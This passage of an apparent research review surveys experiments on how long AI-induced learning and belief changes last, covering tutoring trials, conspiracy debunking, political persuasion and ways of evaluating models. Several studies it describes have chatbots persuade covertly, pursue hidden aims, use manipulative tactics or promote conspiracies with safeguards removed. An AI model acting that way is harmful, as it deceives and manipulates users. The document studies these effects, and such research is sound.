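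Reviews of AI in education are more positive than these experiments might suggest. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025 that associate LLM use with moderate to large improvements in achievement and knowledge, but notes that studies of long-term effects do not yet exist. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (2026) pools only randomised trials. In 12 trials with 955 participants, personalised learning aids based on LLMs raised knowledge test scores by an average of 0.53 SD. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, and results varied widely between trials. A new trial's effect would probably fall between −0.81 and 1.88 SD, so the average is little help to a medical school choosing a tool. The average also covers knowledge in general rather than retained knowledge.

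Trials of AI tutors suggest one reason for the disagreement. Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with no AI, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot or a tutoring version that offered hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In the exam that followed, which they took without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the no-AI group.

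Kestin and colleagues got an even better result in a trial with 194 Harvard physics students. Those who worked at home with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than those who attended a well-taught interactive class on the same material. Both trials tested students soon after the lesson, so they show only that a well-designed tutor can match or beat good alternatives in the short term. A follow-up a month later would be easy in a school, where the students are still in the same building.

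| Study and participants | What people used | Later test without the tools | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcaui: 120 students, 85 tested | ChatGPT, or study without AI | After 45 days | 57.5% with ChatGPT, 68.5% without | No test at the end of studying |
| Akgun and Toker: 123 students | ChatGPT, Google, e-textbook or nothing | After 3 weeks | ChatGPT's lead over no tool mostly faded for facts but lasted for applying them | 25 to 38 people per group |
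| South Korean experiment: 92 students | ChatGPT, Google and a textbook, on different days | After 2 weeks | ChatGPT's lead over the textbook shrank but remained | Notes, concept maps and tests in every session |
| Ash and colleagues: 1,463 voters, 1,169 at follow-up | BallotBot or the voter guide | After about a week | No difference | First quiz was open-book |
| Rani and colleagues: 105 people, 67 analysed | A chatbot in three sessions | 2 and 4 weeks after the first session | No lasting improvement in judging news | No group without AI |
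| Jaidka and colleagues: about 2,200 people | Chatbot, links, written fact-check or unrelated news | After a week | Small early gain disappeared | Effects too small to measure precisely |
| Melumad and Yun: 10,462 people | AI summaries or web links | None | Shallower knowledge from AI | Immediate outcomes only |
| UK AI Security Institute: voting-age public | Chatbots or internet search | None | Equal gains in political knowledge | Immediate outcomes only |
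| Bastani and colleagues: nearly 1,000 school students | Ordinary chatbot, AI tutor or no AI | Exam in the same session | 17% lower after the ordinary chatbot, no clear loss after the tutor | No delayed test |
| Kestin and colleagues: 194 students | AI tutor or interactive class | Test straight after the lesson | More learned with the tutor | No delayed test |

### Why the results differ

Study time may account for much of the disagreement. Akgun and Toker's students all had the same lab sessions, and the South Korean students all studied for 40 minutes. In both experiments, ChatGPT users did as well as or better than textbook readers. Barcaui's students could stop whenever they felt ready, and those with ChatGPT studied for little more than half as long as the others and did worse. The three experiments differ in too many other ways to be conclusive, but the pattern suggests that a chatbot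 may harm memory mainly by letting people stop studying early.

Whether that counts as harm depends on what people do with the time they save. Barcaui's ChatGPT users spent 2.6 fewer hours preparing their presentations. A student who had to give a talk and would never need the subject again might be better off this way. A researcher could separate the effects of time and tool by randomly assigning each person a source and either a fixed study period or the freedom to stop when they choose.

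People can also put in less effort in the same amount of time. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (2026) suggests this could happen because someone using a search engine has to choose keywords, open pages and compare their contents, while someone using AI receives an assembled answer and may skip the comparing and checking. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* summarises an experiment in which people who researched a question with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, and seemed to engage with the question less deeply.

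However, how engaged people feel is not a reliable measure of how much they learn. The same paper describes another experiment in which students who used ChatGPT reported becoming more engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. Chatbots also don't always make people passive. In the South Korean experiment, students searched, clicked, highlighted and typed more with ChatGPT than with the textbook, and completed about as many notes. The researchers had required them to write down questions and answers, which may have kept them working with either source.

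What people retain also depends on the quality of the materials. ChatGPT could answer Akgun and Toker's factual questions directly, while students with the textbook had to find the relevant pages, so the ChatGPT group's early lead may have come partly from covering more of the quiz material. In another comparison, both groups used the same voter guide and scored the same a week later.

The most promising explanation for teachers and developers is that retention depends on whether the tool supplies answers or makes people think. Bastani and colleagues' two chatbots used the same underlying model, and the one that gave hints avoided most of the damage. In Rani and colleagues' transcripts, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes at the start of sessions (a correlation of 0.46), and people whose chatbot gave away the answer at once tended to be worse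 (−0.31). These correlations are exploratory, and the chatbot may instead have responded differently to people who were already good at the task.

Jaidka and colleagues' chatbot asked a question at every step, yet its benefit disappeared within a week, so questions alone are evidently not enough to make it last. One possible reason is that people answered questions about a claim the chatbot would soon settle for them, and never practised the procedure alone. Barcaui recommends that students first study and quiz themselves without AI, then use it to find gaps in their answers and ask follow-up questions over the following weeks. This advice fits what psychologists know about memory, but he did not test it.

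The best way to find out which features of a chatbot affect what people retain is to change one at a time. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) reports two laboratory experiments on learning with an LLM that were identical except that participants could copy and paste only in the second. To test hints in the same way, a researcher could give two groups the same chatbot, facts and 40 minutes, but withhold the answer from one group until they had attempted it. Giving a closed-book test to some participants in each group on the first day and to the others a month later would show whether the extra effort helped people learn more, forget less or both.

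### Knowing less and believing something false

A wrong answer in these tests may be a guess, like Tom's about reheated rice, or a firm belief, like Leila's. Scores from most of the student experiments can't be used to distinguish the two. Barcaui's ChatGPT users answered 42.5% of the questions incorrectly or not at all, but they did not necessarily hold false beliefs about that much of the material. If everyone either knew an answer or guessed blindly among the five options, ChatGPT users knew about 47% of the answers and the others knew about 61%. The scores would be the same whether students simply didn't know the rest or firmly believed some wrong answers they had picked up from ChatGPT, a website or each other.

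Ash and colleagues asked voters how certain they were of their answers. In the quiz a week later, about 41% of the guide group's answers were either confident but wrong or unsure but right. The share among BallotBot users was 0.7 points lower, a difference well within chance. This gives no sign that the chatbot left voters with more misplaced certainty, but because the measure combines two opposite errors, a fall in unsure right answers could hide a rise in confident wrong ones.

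Jaidka and colleagues measured belief more directly, by asking people how true or fake each caption seemed. They also describe an earlier experiment with 894 people in the US and India. Participants who received political information from a chatbot felt more confident and thought they had learned more than those who read the same information as a list, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones. That combination is more worrying than a low quiz score, because confident people have little reason to check what they believe.

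Even a chatbot that never makes a factual error could leave people feeling that they understand more than they do, because its explanations are fluent. Barcaui suspects that something like this happened to his students and calls it "borrowed competence", though he acknowledges that he did not measure it. Asking the students to rate their confidence after each of his 20 questions would have taken a few extra minutes and shown how many of their wrong answers they believed.

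## How long belief changes from AI conversations last

In the learning experiments, chatbots mostly supplied information. Researchers have also instructed chatbots to change people's minds, then checked weeks or months later whether the change had lasted. Changes in beliefs about conspiracy theories barely faded over two months, while more than half of the change in political attitudes disappeared within a month.

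### Conspiracy theories people already believed

Costello, Pennycook and Rand report the most durable effect in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which describes an experiment from January 2024. The 774 Americans in the analysis each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated how confident they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned about 60% of them to three rounds of conversation in which the model argued against the theory and responded to the evidence they had given. The rest chatted with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs.

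The conversations averaged about eight minutes, and the debunking ones lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated ones. Ten days and two months later, belief had not changed detectably since the end of the conversation. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 points either way.

That comparison follows belief over time, which can hide fading, as it did in Corbett and Tangen's study of psychology myths. An analysis by Costello and colleagues provides a check. They assumed that the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had gone back to their starting beliefs, and still found an effect of 12.7 points (95% interval 9.5 to 15.9). If the initial effect of 16.8 points had lasted in full among everyone else, the result would have been about 14.4 points (0.86 × 16.8). The interval is therefore consistent with participants who completed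 the follow-up losing anywhere from none to about a third of the effect.

The researchers also asked about 15 popular conspiracy theories. For the ones that participants believed at the start but did not discuss, belief fell by 6.1 points more in the debunking group than in the comparison group. After two months the gap was 5.3 points, a persistence ratio of 0.88.

The debunking effect may have lasted because people came away with specific reasons they could recall later. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes of the effect one at a time in experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect held up when they told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's answers or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the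 AI to persuade without facts or arguments. These experiments measured immediate belief, so they can't confirm that facts make the effect last. Facts alone are evidently not enough, because chatbots also used many facts in political conversations whose effects faded much faster.

It is harder to test whether false beliefs planted by a chatbot last as long. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened and used a second chatbot to correct the false claims, which brought belief to 5.8 points below its starting level.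 Researchers owe participants this correction, but it prevents them from measuring whether the false belief would have lasted two months. A follow-up could still test whether the correction lasts, which is a reasonable concern because belief in corrected myths often returns.

### Carrying doubt over to a new event

Costello and colleagues tested a debunking chatbot within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people with conspiratorial views) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). The chatbot had little evidence to draw on. It lowered belief by about seven points more than an unrelated chat did, less than half its effect on established theories.

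Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and 270 of the original believers answered follow-up questions about this second incident. Those who had discussed the first attempt with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people, compared with the rest.

The researchers did not find the same pattern after Kirk's death. They asked 872 returning participants about an attack on a church in Michigan. The debunking group's belief in a conspiracy was only 0.5 points lower on a 100-point scale (95% interval from 3.3 lower to 2.4 higher). The debunking group believed other popular conspiracy theories slightly less, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for selective dropout.

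Applying doubt to a new event is harder than remembering why a particular theory was wrong. Someone could keep rejecting the theory about Kirk and still suspect a cover-up in Michigan. The researchers did not ask about the original events again, so their results show how far doubt spread but not how long the original change lasted.

### Political attitudes after a month

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for positions on British political issues in conversations with nearly 77,000 people. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, about as long as the conversations on conspiracy theories. The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. When the researchers contacted participants again one month after the first of three experiments, between 36% and 42% of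 the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Lin and colleagues had a chatbot argue for one of the two leading candidates in elections in the US, Canada and Poland, then compared people who had heard opposite cases. When US participants were asked how they would vote if the election were that day, support for Kamala Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris conversation than after the pro-Trump one. The effects on support for each candidate were larger in Canada (8.4 and 9.8 points) and Poland (9.5 and 6.3 points). In Canada, support for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after an ordinary persuasive conversation, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence.

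Of the US effect on candidate preference, about 26% remained after more than a month, though the data were also compatible with none.

### AI and expert persuaders after ten months

The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). British participants discussed one of ten policies by text with an AI system or a human, without being told which. The humans included ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers, who raise money for charities by talking to strangers. The AI systems were more persuasive than each of these groups, even after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place.

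The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Opinions formed from so many claims might fade especially fast, because people have less time to think each one through.

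A total of 2,782 people rated the policies again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

| Persuader | Immediately | At follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

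The results do not establish that persuasion by AI lasts longer, even though the AI's effect was still detectable and the humans' was not. Dividing the ends of each interval by the immediate effect suggests that roughly 3% to 26% of the AI's effect remained, and anything up to 26% of the humans'. It is clearer that the AI's lead narrowed, from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers did not register their plans for the follow-up in advance, so they could have chosen the analysis after seeing the data. They report that the AI's lead remained when they checked for dropout.

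A separate experiment tested behaviour. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15p more. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

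### Did moral judgments keep shifting?

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgments grew over about two weeks. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment if the participant's rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5. In the other four, it discussed neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each situation again straight away, and 47 of them rated the situations a third time about two weeks later.

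The researchers calculated an index of how much ratings had changed in proportion to their starting values. For the persuasive conversations, a positive index means people moved toward the position the chatbot argued for.

| Type of conversation | Immediately | After 2 weeks | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 0.087 | 0.158 | 0.071 |
| Neutral | −0.020 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Difference | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.021 |

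About 70% of the rise after persuasive conversations also occurred after neutral ones, so persuasion probably did not cause that part. The remaining 0.021 is too small to distinguish from chance with 47 people. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating was 0.50 points below its starting level immediately afterward and 0.67 points below it two weeks later. In the neutral rounds, it was 0.03 points below and then 0.20. The difference was 0.47 points both times, so the effect of persuasion appears to have lasted two weeks without getting stronger.

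Even the lasting part of the change is uncertain, because it may partly reflect regression to the mean. The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and high and low ratings tend to drift that way anyway. The neutral rounds mixed high and low ratings, whose drifts would partly cancel out, so subtracting the average change in those rounds may not remove the problem. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction of every argument at random would have been a stronger safeguard.

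Participants also rated how severely the person in each situation should be punished. These ratings moved slightly toward the chatbot's position at first, but the overall effect had disappeared two weeks later. The researchers had told the chatbot to target judgments of immorality. People can apparently change their minds about how wrong an act is without lastingly changing how severely they think the person should be punished.

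### Why some effects last longer than others

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, provide the most detailed record of a single effect fading. In a side experiment, they paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was randomly assigned either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted answers to five questions by 0.17 SD that week. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 SD after five to eight weeks, and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

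The table puts this alongside the other results.

| Subject | Delay | Share of effect left | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories people named themselves | 2 months | About two thirds or more | Main test followed belief over time |
| Psychology myths (Corbett and Tangen) | 2 months | 58% | Rough 95% interval from 30% to 79% |
| Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | About 60% | Not registered in advance |
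| Social media and mental health | 9 weeks | About 16% | Compatible with no remaining effect |
| UK policies, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% | One model |
| US presidential candidates | More than a month | 26% | Compatible with no remaining effect |
| UK policies, AI compared with experts | About 10 months | 14% | Not registered in advance |
| Moral judgments | 2 weeks | 100% to 120% | 47 people |

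The 14% for UK policies is lower than the 36% to 42% in the earlier British experiment, but people had about ten times as long to change their minds again. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% every month, less than 0.1% of it would be left after ten months. The two experiments used different models and issues, so their results can't be joined into a single curve, but together they suggest that most of the fading happens early. Readers of a study that stops at one month could easily underestimate the long-run loss, because the study misses later fading, or overestimate it, if they assume the early rate continues.

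**Topic and question type.** Belief changes may last longer when they depend on a single fact. One decisive fact can lead a person to reject a conspiracy theory, and it is still decisive two months later. Attitudes to rent control or a candidate combine many considerations, and a single conversation supplies only some of them. The social media experiment is a small test of this idea because it asked the same people both kinds of question. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was 0.19 SD lower at first and still 0.11 SD lower after eight weeks. The overall judgment that social media does more good than harm rose by 0.07 SD at first, with no detectable effect later. Because that initial rise was so small, chance could explain the difference between the two results.

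Topic cannot fully explain why one effect faded more than the other, since myths about psychology also concern matters of fact. Corbett and Tangen used a similar procedure to the conspiracy experiment, including the same topics for the unrelated chats, yet their effect faded more. Chance may account for much of the gap. The conspiracy believers had also chosen the theory and given their own evidence for it, and they may have remembered a rebuttal of that evidence more easily than one of a statement from a list.

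**Later exposure.** Voters keep hearing arguments about candidates after the conversation, which can shrink the difference between the groups. Suppose a chatbot tells one group about a candidate's tax plan, and a month later the plan is widely covered in the news. The comparison group then learns about it too, so the measured effect fades even though nobody has forgotten anything. This is less likely to happen with conspiracy theories, because few people probably come across a detailed rebuttal of their own theory in the news. None of these experiments varied what people encountered during the delay, so this explanation is untested.

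Some of the differences between persistence estimates come from how they are calculated. For the same US voters, comparing the groups as randomised gives 26%, while the persistence coefficient gives 34%. The estimate also depends on the immediate effect as much as the later one. If people who have just finished a conversation answer in line with it partly to be consistent, the first measurement will be too high, and the share left will look too low even if their real views have hardly changed.

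### Eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use

In all of these experiments, researchers made sure the conversation took place. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a company secretly instructed a chatbot to argue for a policy while people used it for other tasks. They built their own assistant, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent at least four weeks getting used to the assistant by using it for tasks such as planning trips. They could also import their preferences from the AI system they normally used.

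The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** the assistant argued against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. Its instructions were to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two.
- **Ordinary assistant (1,106 people):** the same assistant without those instructions.
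- **One overt conversation (632 people):** the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, followed by a single conversation in the final survey in which a chatbot openly argued against the person's view.

The team chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

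By the end of the eight weeks, covert persuasion had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support, respectively.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them was about 0.07 SD, still a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The covert conversations also contained much less about basic income, with a median of 54 words in sentences that named it, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings later heard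 more than twice as many persuasive arguments as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

Differences in timing make the comparison harder to interpret. Participants in the overt group rated basic income minutes after their conversation. Those in the covert group might have read a passing remark that morning or seven weeks earlier, so their result already includes some forgetting. The covert effect was 0.10 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.06 SD among those with an opening in the previous week. This suggests that the effect fades, but people who had just been discussing money may differ from the rest in other ways.

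If the overt effect faded like the effects on UK policies, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, which is still about four times the covert effect, and 0.05 SD after ten months, which is close to the covert effect. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first to measure how much of both effects lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the much larger overt effect lasted.

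The covert campaign also had drawbacks for a company that might run it. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD), and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). A company could make its assistant argue more forcefully or raise the subject more often, but users would then be more likely to notice.

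### Questions that users raise themselves

The field experiment suggests that a chatbot has little influence on subjects its users rarely discuss. It is much weaker evidence about the questions people choose to ask. Someone who asks whether to take leftover antibiotics for a cold reads a whole answer on that subject when they want to know. The side experiment on social media is closer to this situation, because the chatbot's instructions applied only when the participant brought up the subject, but the researchers had paid people to bring it up.

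The average effect across all users can also be tiny even when the effect on the few who ask about a topic is substantial. Suppose 2% of users ask about a medicine, the answer shifts their belief by 0.36 SD, and 40% of that shift remains after a month. The average effect across all users would be 0.02 × 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.003 SD, which no realistic study could detect. Among those who asked, it would be 0.144 SD. The average over all voters matters most for an election, but the effect on those who asked matters more for a medicine because they are likely to act on the answer.

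Researchers could measure this by randomly giving each user's assistant one of two sets of instructions that apply only once the user raises the subject, then following everyone who raises it. Because the instructions don't affect a user's first question on the subject, the two groups should be alike. But it would be hard to find enough of these users. Abortion queries made up 0.04% of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform, and immigration queries 0.3%. At those rates, the roughly 200,000 conversations that participants held during the eight weeks would include about 80 on abortion and 600 on immigration, while detecting an effect of 0.144 SD takes about 1,500 people.

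## Using delayed belief tests to evaluate AI systems

Suppose a developer releases a new model on 1 March and researchers begin a delayed test that day. They spend two weeks recruiting people and running the conversations, wait two months, then spend perhaps two weeks on the follow-up and analysis. The result arrives in June, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Even studies without a delay can be out of date when they appear. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, among others, and came out in July 2026. By August, *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) was using GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

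A model can also change during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model started refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. A delayed test of a single conversation needs the version to stay the same only while participants are talking to it, because nobody uses it at the follow-up. But a study of several weeks' regular use needs a fixed version throughout, which only the developer can guarantee.

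### Keeping up with new models

A standing panel would save some of this time. Its members would already have agreed to take part in several studies and answered the background questions, so conversations could start on release day. With a new batch of members each month, researchers would get a two-month result every month, although each result would still describe a model from two months earlier.

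The panel would have to be large. In the earlier example, detecting a lasting effect of 0.144 SD took about 1,900 recruits for two groups. Testing six releases a year would therefore take about 11,400 people if each person took part once a year. Many would also drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users in which only 37.1% answered again about a year later.

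People who keep taking part also become less like ordinary users. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group found the chatbot more competent and useful as the sessions went on, and felt closer to it. Someone in their fifth study may accept an answer that a newcomer would question, or expect a test and try to memorise the answer. Researchers can check for this by including newcomers in every batch. Each batch also needs its own comparison group, because public knowledge changes. If some members of each batch talk to the same older model, researchers can tell whether a larger effect comes from the new model or from a change in the people.

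Another approach is to test design features that developers carry over from one model to the next. Trattner's protocol, for example, compares a tool that gives its verdict first with one that asks for the user's judgment first. If the order has the same effect in several models, the result will still be useful after those models are replaced. There is some reason to expect such consistency, because Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between six models' effects on people's views, although people rated the conversations quite differently. However, they measured belief only immediately after the conversations, and a lack of significant differences does not show that the models were equivalent.

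Developers could test more cheaply by using their existing staged releases. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees points out that companies often cannot give a new product to everyone at once. If early access depends on chance or server capacity, researchers can compare early and late users as in an experiment. For a two-month test, late users would have to wait at least two months, which is longer than many companies would accept.

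### When can an early measure replace a delayed test?

The fastest solution is to predict retained belief from something measured on the first day, which statisticians call a surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the usual condition, which dates from 1989: once you know the early result, knowing which treatment someone received doesn't help you predict the later result. If immediate belief met this condition, two people who were equally sure of an answer after their conversations would be equally likely to believe it two months later, whichever chatbots they had used.

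Immediate recall was not an adequate substitute for delayed recall in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, because self-testing had strengthened memory in a way the first test did not show. Even when the treatments have no special effect on memory, an early measure can fail if users differ in how much they retain.

In this invented example, two chatbots answer questions about antibiotics. Half of their users are parents of young children, who hear about antibiotics again at the doctor's and keep 90% of any change in what they know. The other users keep 10%. Chatbot A explains the basics, which most parents already know. Chatbot B explains children's infections. The table shows the gain in correct answers, in percentage points, relative to a comparison group.

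| | Parents, immediately | Others, immediately | Average, immediately | Parents, 2 months | Others, 2 months | Average, 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10 | 40 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Chatbot B | 30 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 1 | 14 |

An evaluator who stopped measuring on the first day would choose A, although B's lasting benefit is more than twice as large. Stopping early can also make a harmful system look helpful. Suppose A confused parents and lowered their score by 5 points instead of raising it by 10. Its average effect would be a gain of 17.5 points immediately and a loss of 0.25 points after two months. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the early measure but harms the outcome that matters. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) treats this mistake as more serious than overlooking a treatment that works.

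Online platforms have the most experience with this problem, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about what users do months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts thought effects rarely change direction. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions often involved content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from its post ranking. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

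These experiments measured how much people used a service, and beliefs may behave differently. But a chatbot that pleases users with simple, confident answers seems closer to the clickbait example than to a typical Netflix experiment. Before an early measure replaces a delayed test of such a chatbot, it should meet these requirements:

- It has ranked systems in the same order as delayed tests did, in experiments that its designers did not use to develop it.
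- Those experiments changed the same kind of thing. A measure that works for longer explanations may not work for reminders.
- It works within important groups of users, such as the parents in the example, as well as on average.
- It still works once developers try to improve it. One expert at the workshop warned that a team judged by activity on day seven could send everyone a notification every seven days.

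All of these require some delayed tests, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate an early measure without them. Each test date also needs different participants. If the same people answer twice, a group that happens to be well informed will score high both times, and the early and late results will seem to agree even if the chatbot had no effect. Testing one group immediately and another only at follow-up avoids this.

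There are too few experiments to validate an early measure for AI conversations. In the existing ones, the share of the effect left at follow-up ranges from about 14% after ten months to nearly all after two months, so no single conversion factor would work. If two months is too long to wait, a test after one or two weeks is a better compromise than one on the same day, because Roediger and Karpicke's ranking had already reversed by the second day.

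### What existing projects measure

Policy questions have no set of correct answers to score beliefs against, so Hewitt and colleagues compare AI's influence with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Participants state their views before and after. The researchers took 65 proposals from four US polls, on subjects such as tax, energy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans, most of whom discussed one of the topics with an AI model, while a comparison group chatted with one about travel.

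Views tended to move in the same direction after AI conversations as they had in the polls, and the travel group showed no such pattern. However, opinions became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, whereas they had moved closer together in the polls. This increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group.

The experiment had no follow-up. Adding one would not be enough, because the polls used for comparison also recorded opinions before and after the event. If those changes also fade, a fair comparison would set a chatbot's effect after two months against what poll participants think at the same point.

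In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt suggest publishing the results in model cards, the documents that developers release with new models. Since nobody can run a large human experiment for every release, they plan to test each model on simulated users and recruit people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. That would save money, but Bean and colleagues' simulated patients poorly predicted how real people would do. Simulating only the conversation would also miss problems that appear weeks later. Testing a few randomly chosen releases on people, whatever the simulations show, would reveal how much the simulations miss.

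*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models can estimate a conversation's effect on beliefs. In its dataset, PUPPET, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as encouraging people to invest more money or to depend on AI for company. People rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then predicted the second rating from the transcript and the first rating.

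Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, depending on the model. That is well above chance, but the root-mean-square error was 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone, without reading any transcripts, would have been about as accurate.

Averaging over many conversations partly cancels out errors for individuals, but it does not remove a consistent bias. One model overestimated the change by 2.8 points on average, which is more than the 1.9 points that remained of AI's effect on British policy views after ten months. Automated detectors of manipulative language did worse. Of the nine scores that Shen and colleagues tried, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how far beliefs moved, with a correlation of 0.14. They did not follow up with participants, so even a perfect score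 in this test would have predicted only immediate belief.

### What developers and public institutes do

The most detailed published account of a developer testing its own model's effect on beliefs is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The study included 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read cards that argued for one side. They then restated their views and decided whether to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

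The model was usually more persuasive than the cards on policy and investments, but not consistently on supplements. Telling it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, raised the share of its policy responses containing them from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not make it significantly more persuasive on policy. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they believe.

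This work is part of Google DeepMind's safety process. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, which also include cybersecurity. In March 2026, the company described these evaluations as the foundation for how it tests its models for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2026). The study shows that a developer can test beliefs in thousands of people, but it measured those beliefs in the same session as the conversation.

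The UK AI Security Institute's trials of political knowledge also took no measurements after the first day. Paskov and colleagues examined 16 randomised studies that measured something different, how much better people do a task when they have AI. Six of these studies concerned biology or biological risk, and the median study had 110 participants.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should follow users for longer and build what it learns into training. Several of its authors are from Google, but the paper is a research proposal and does not describe what Google does.

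### Should developers aim for retained belief?

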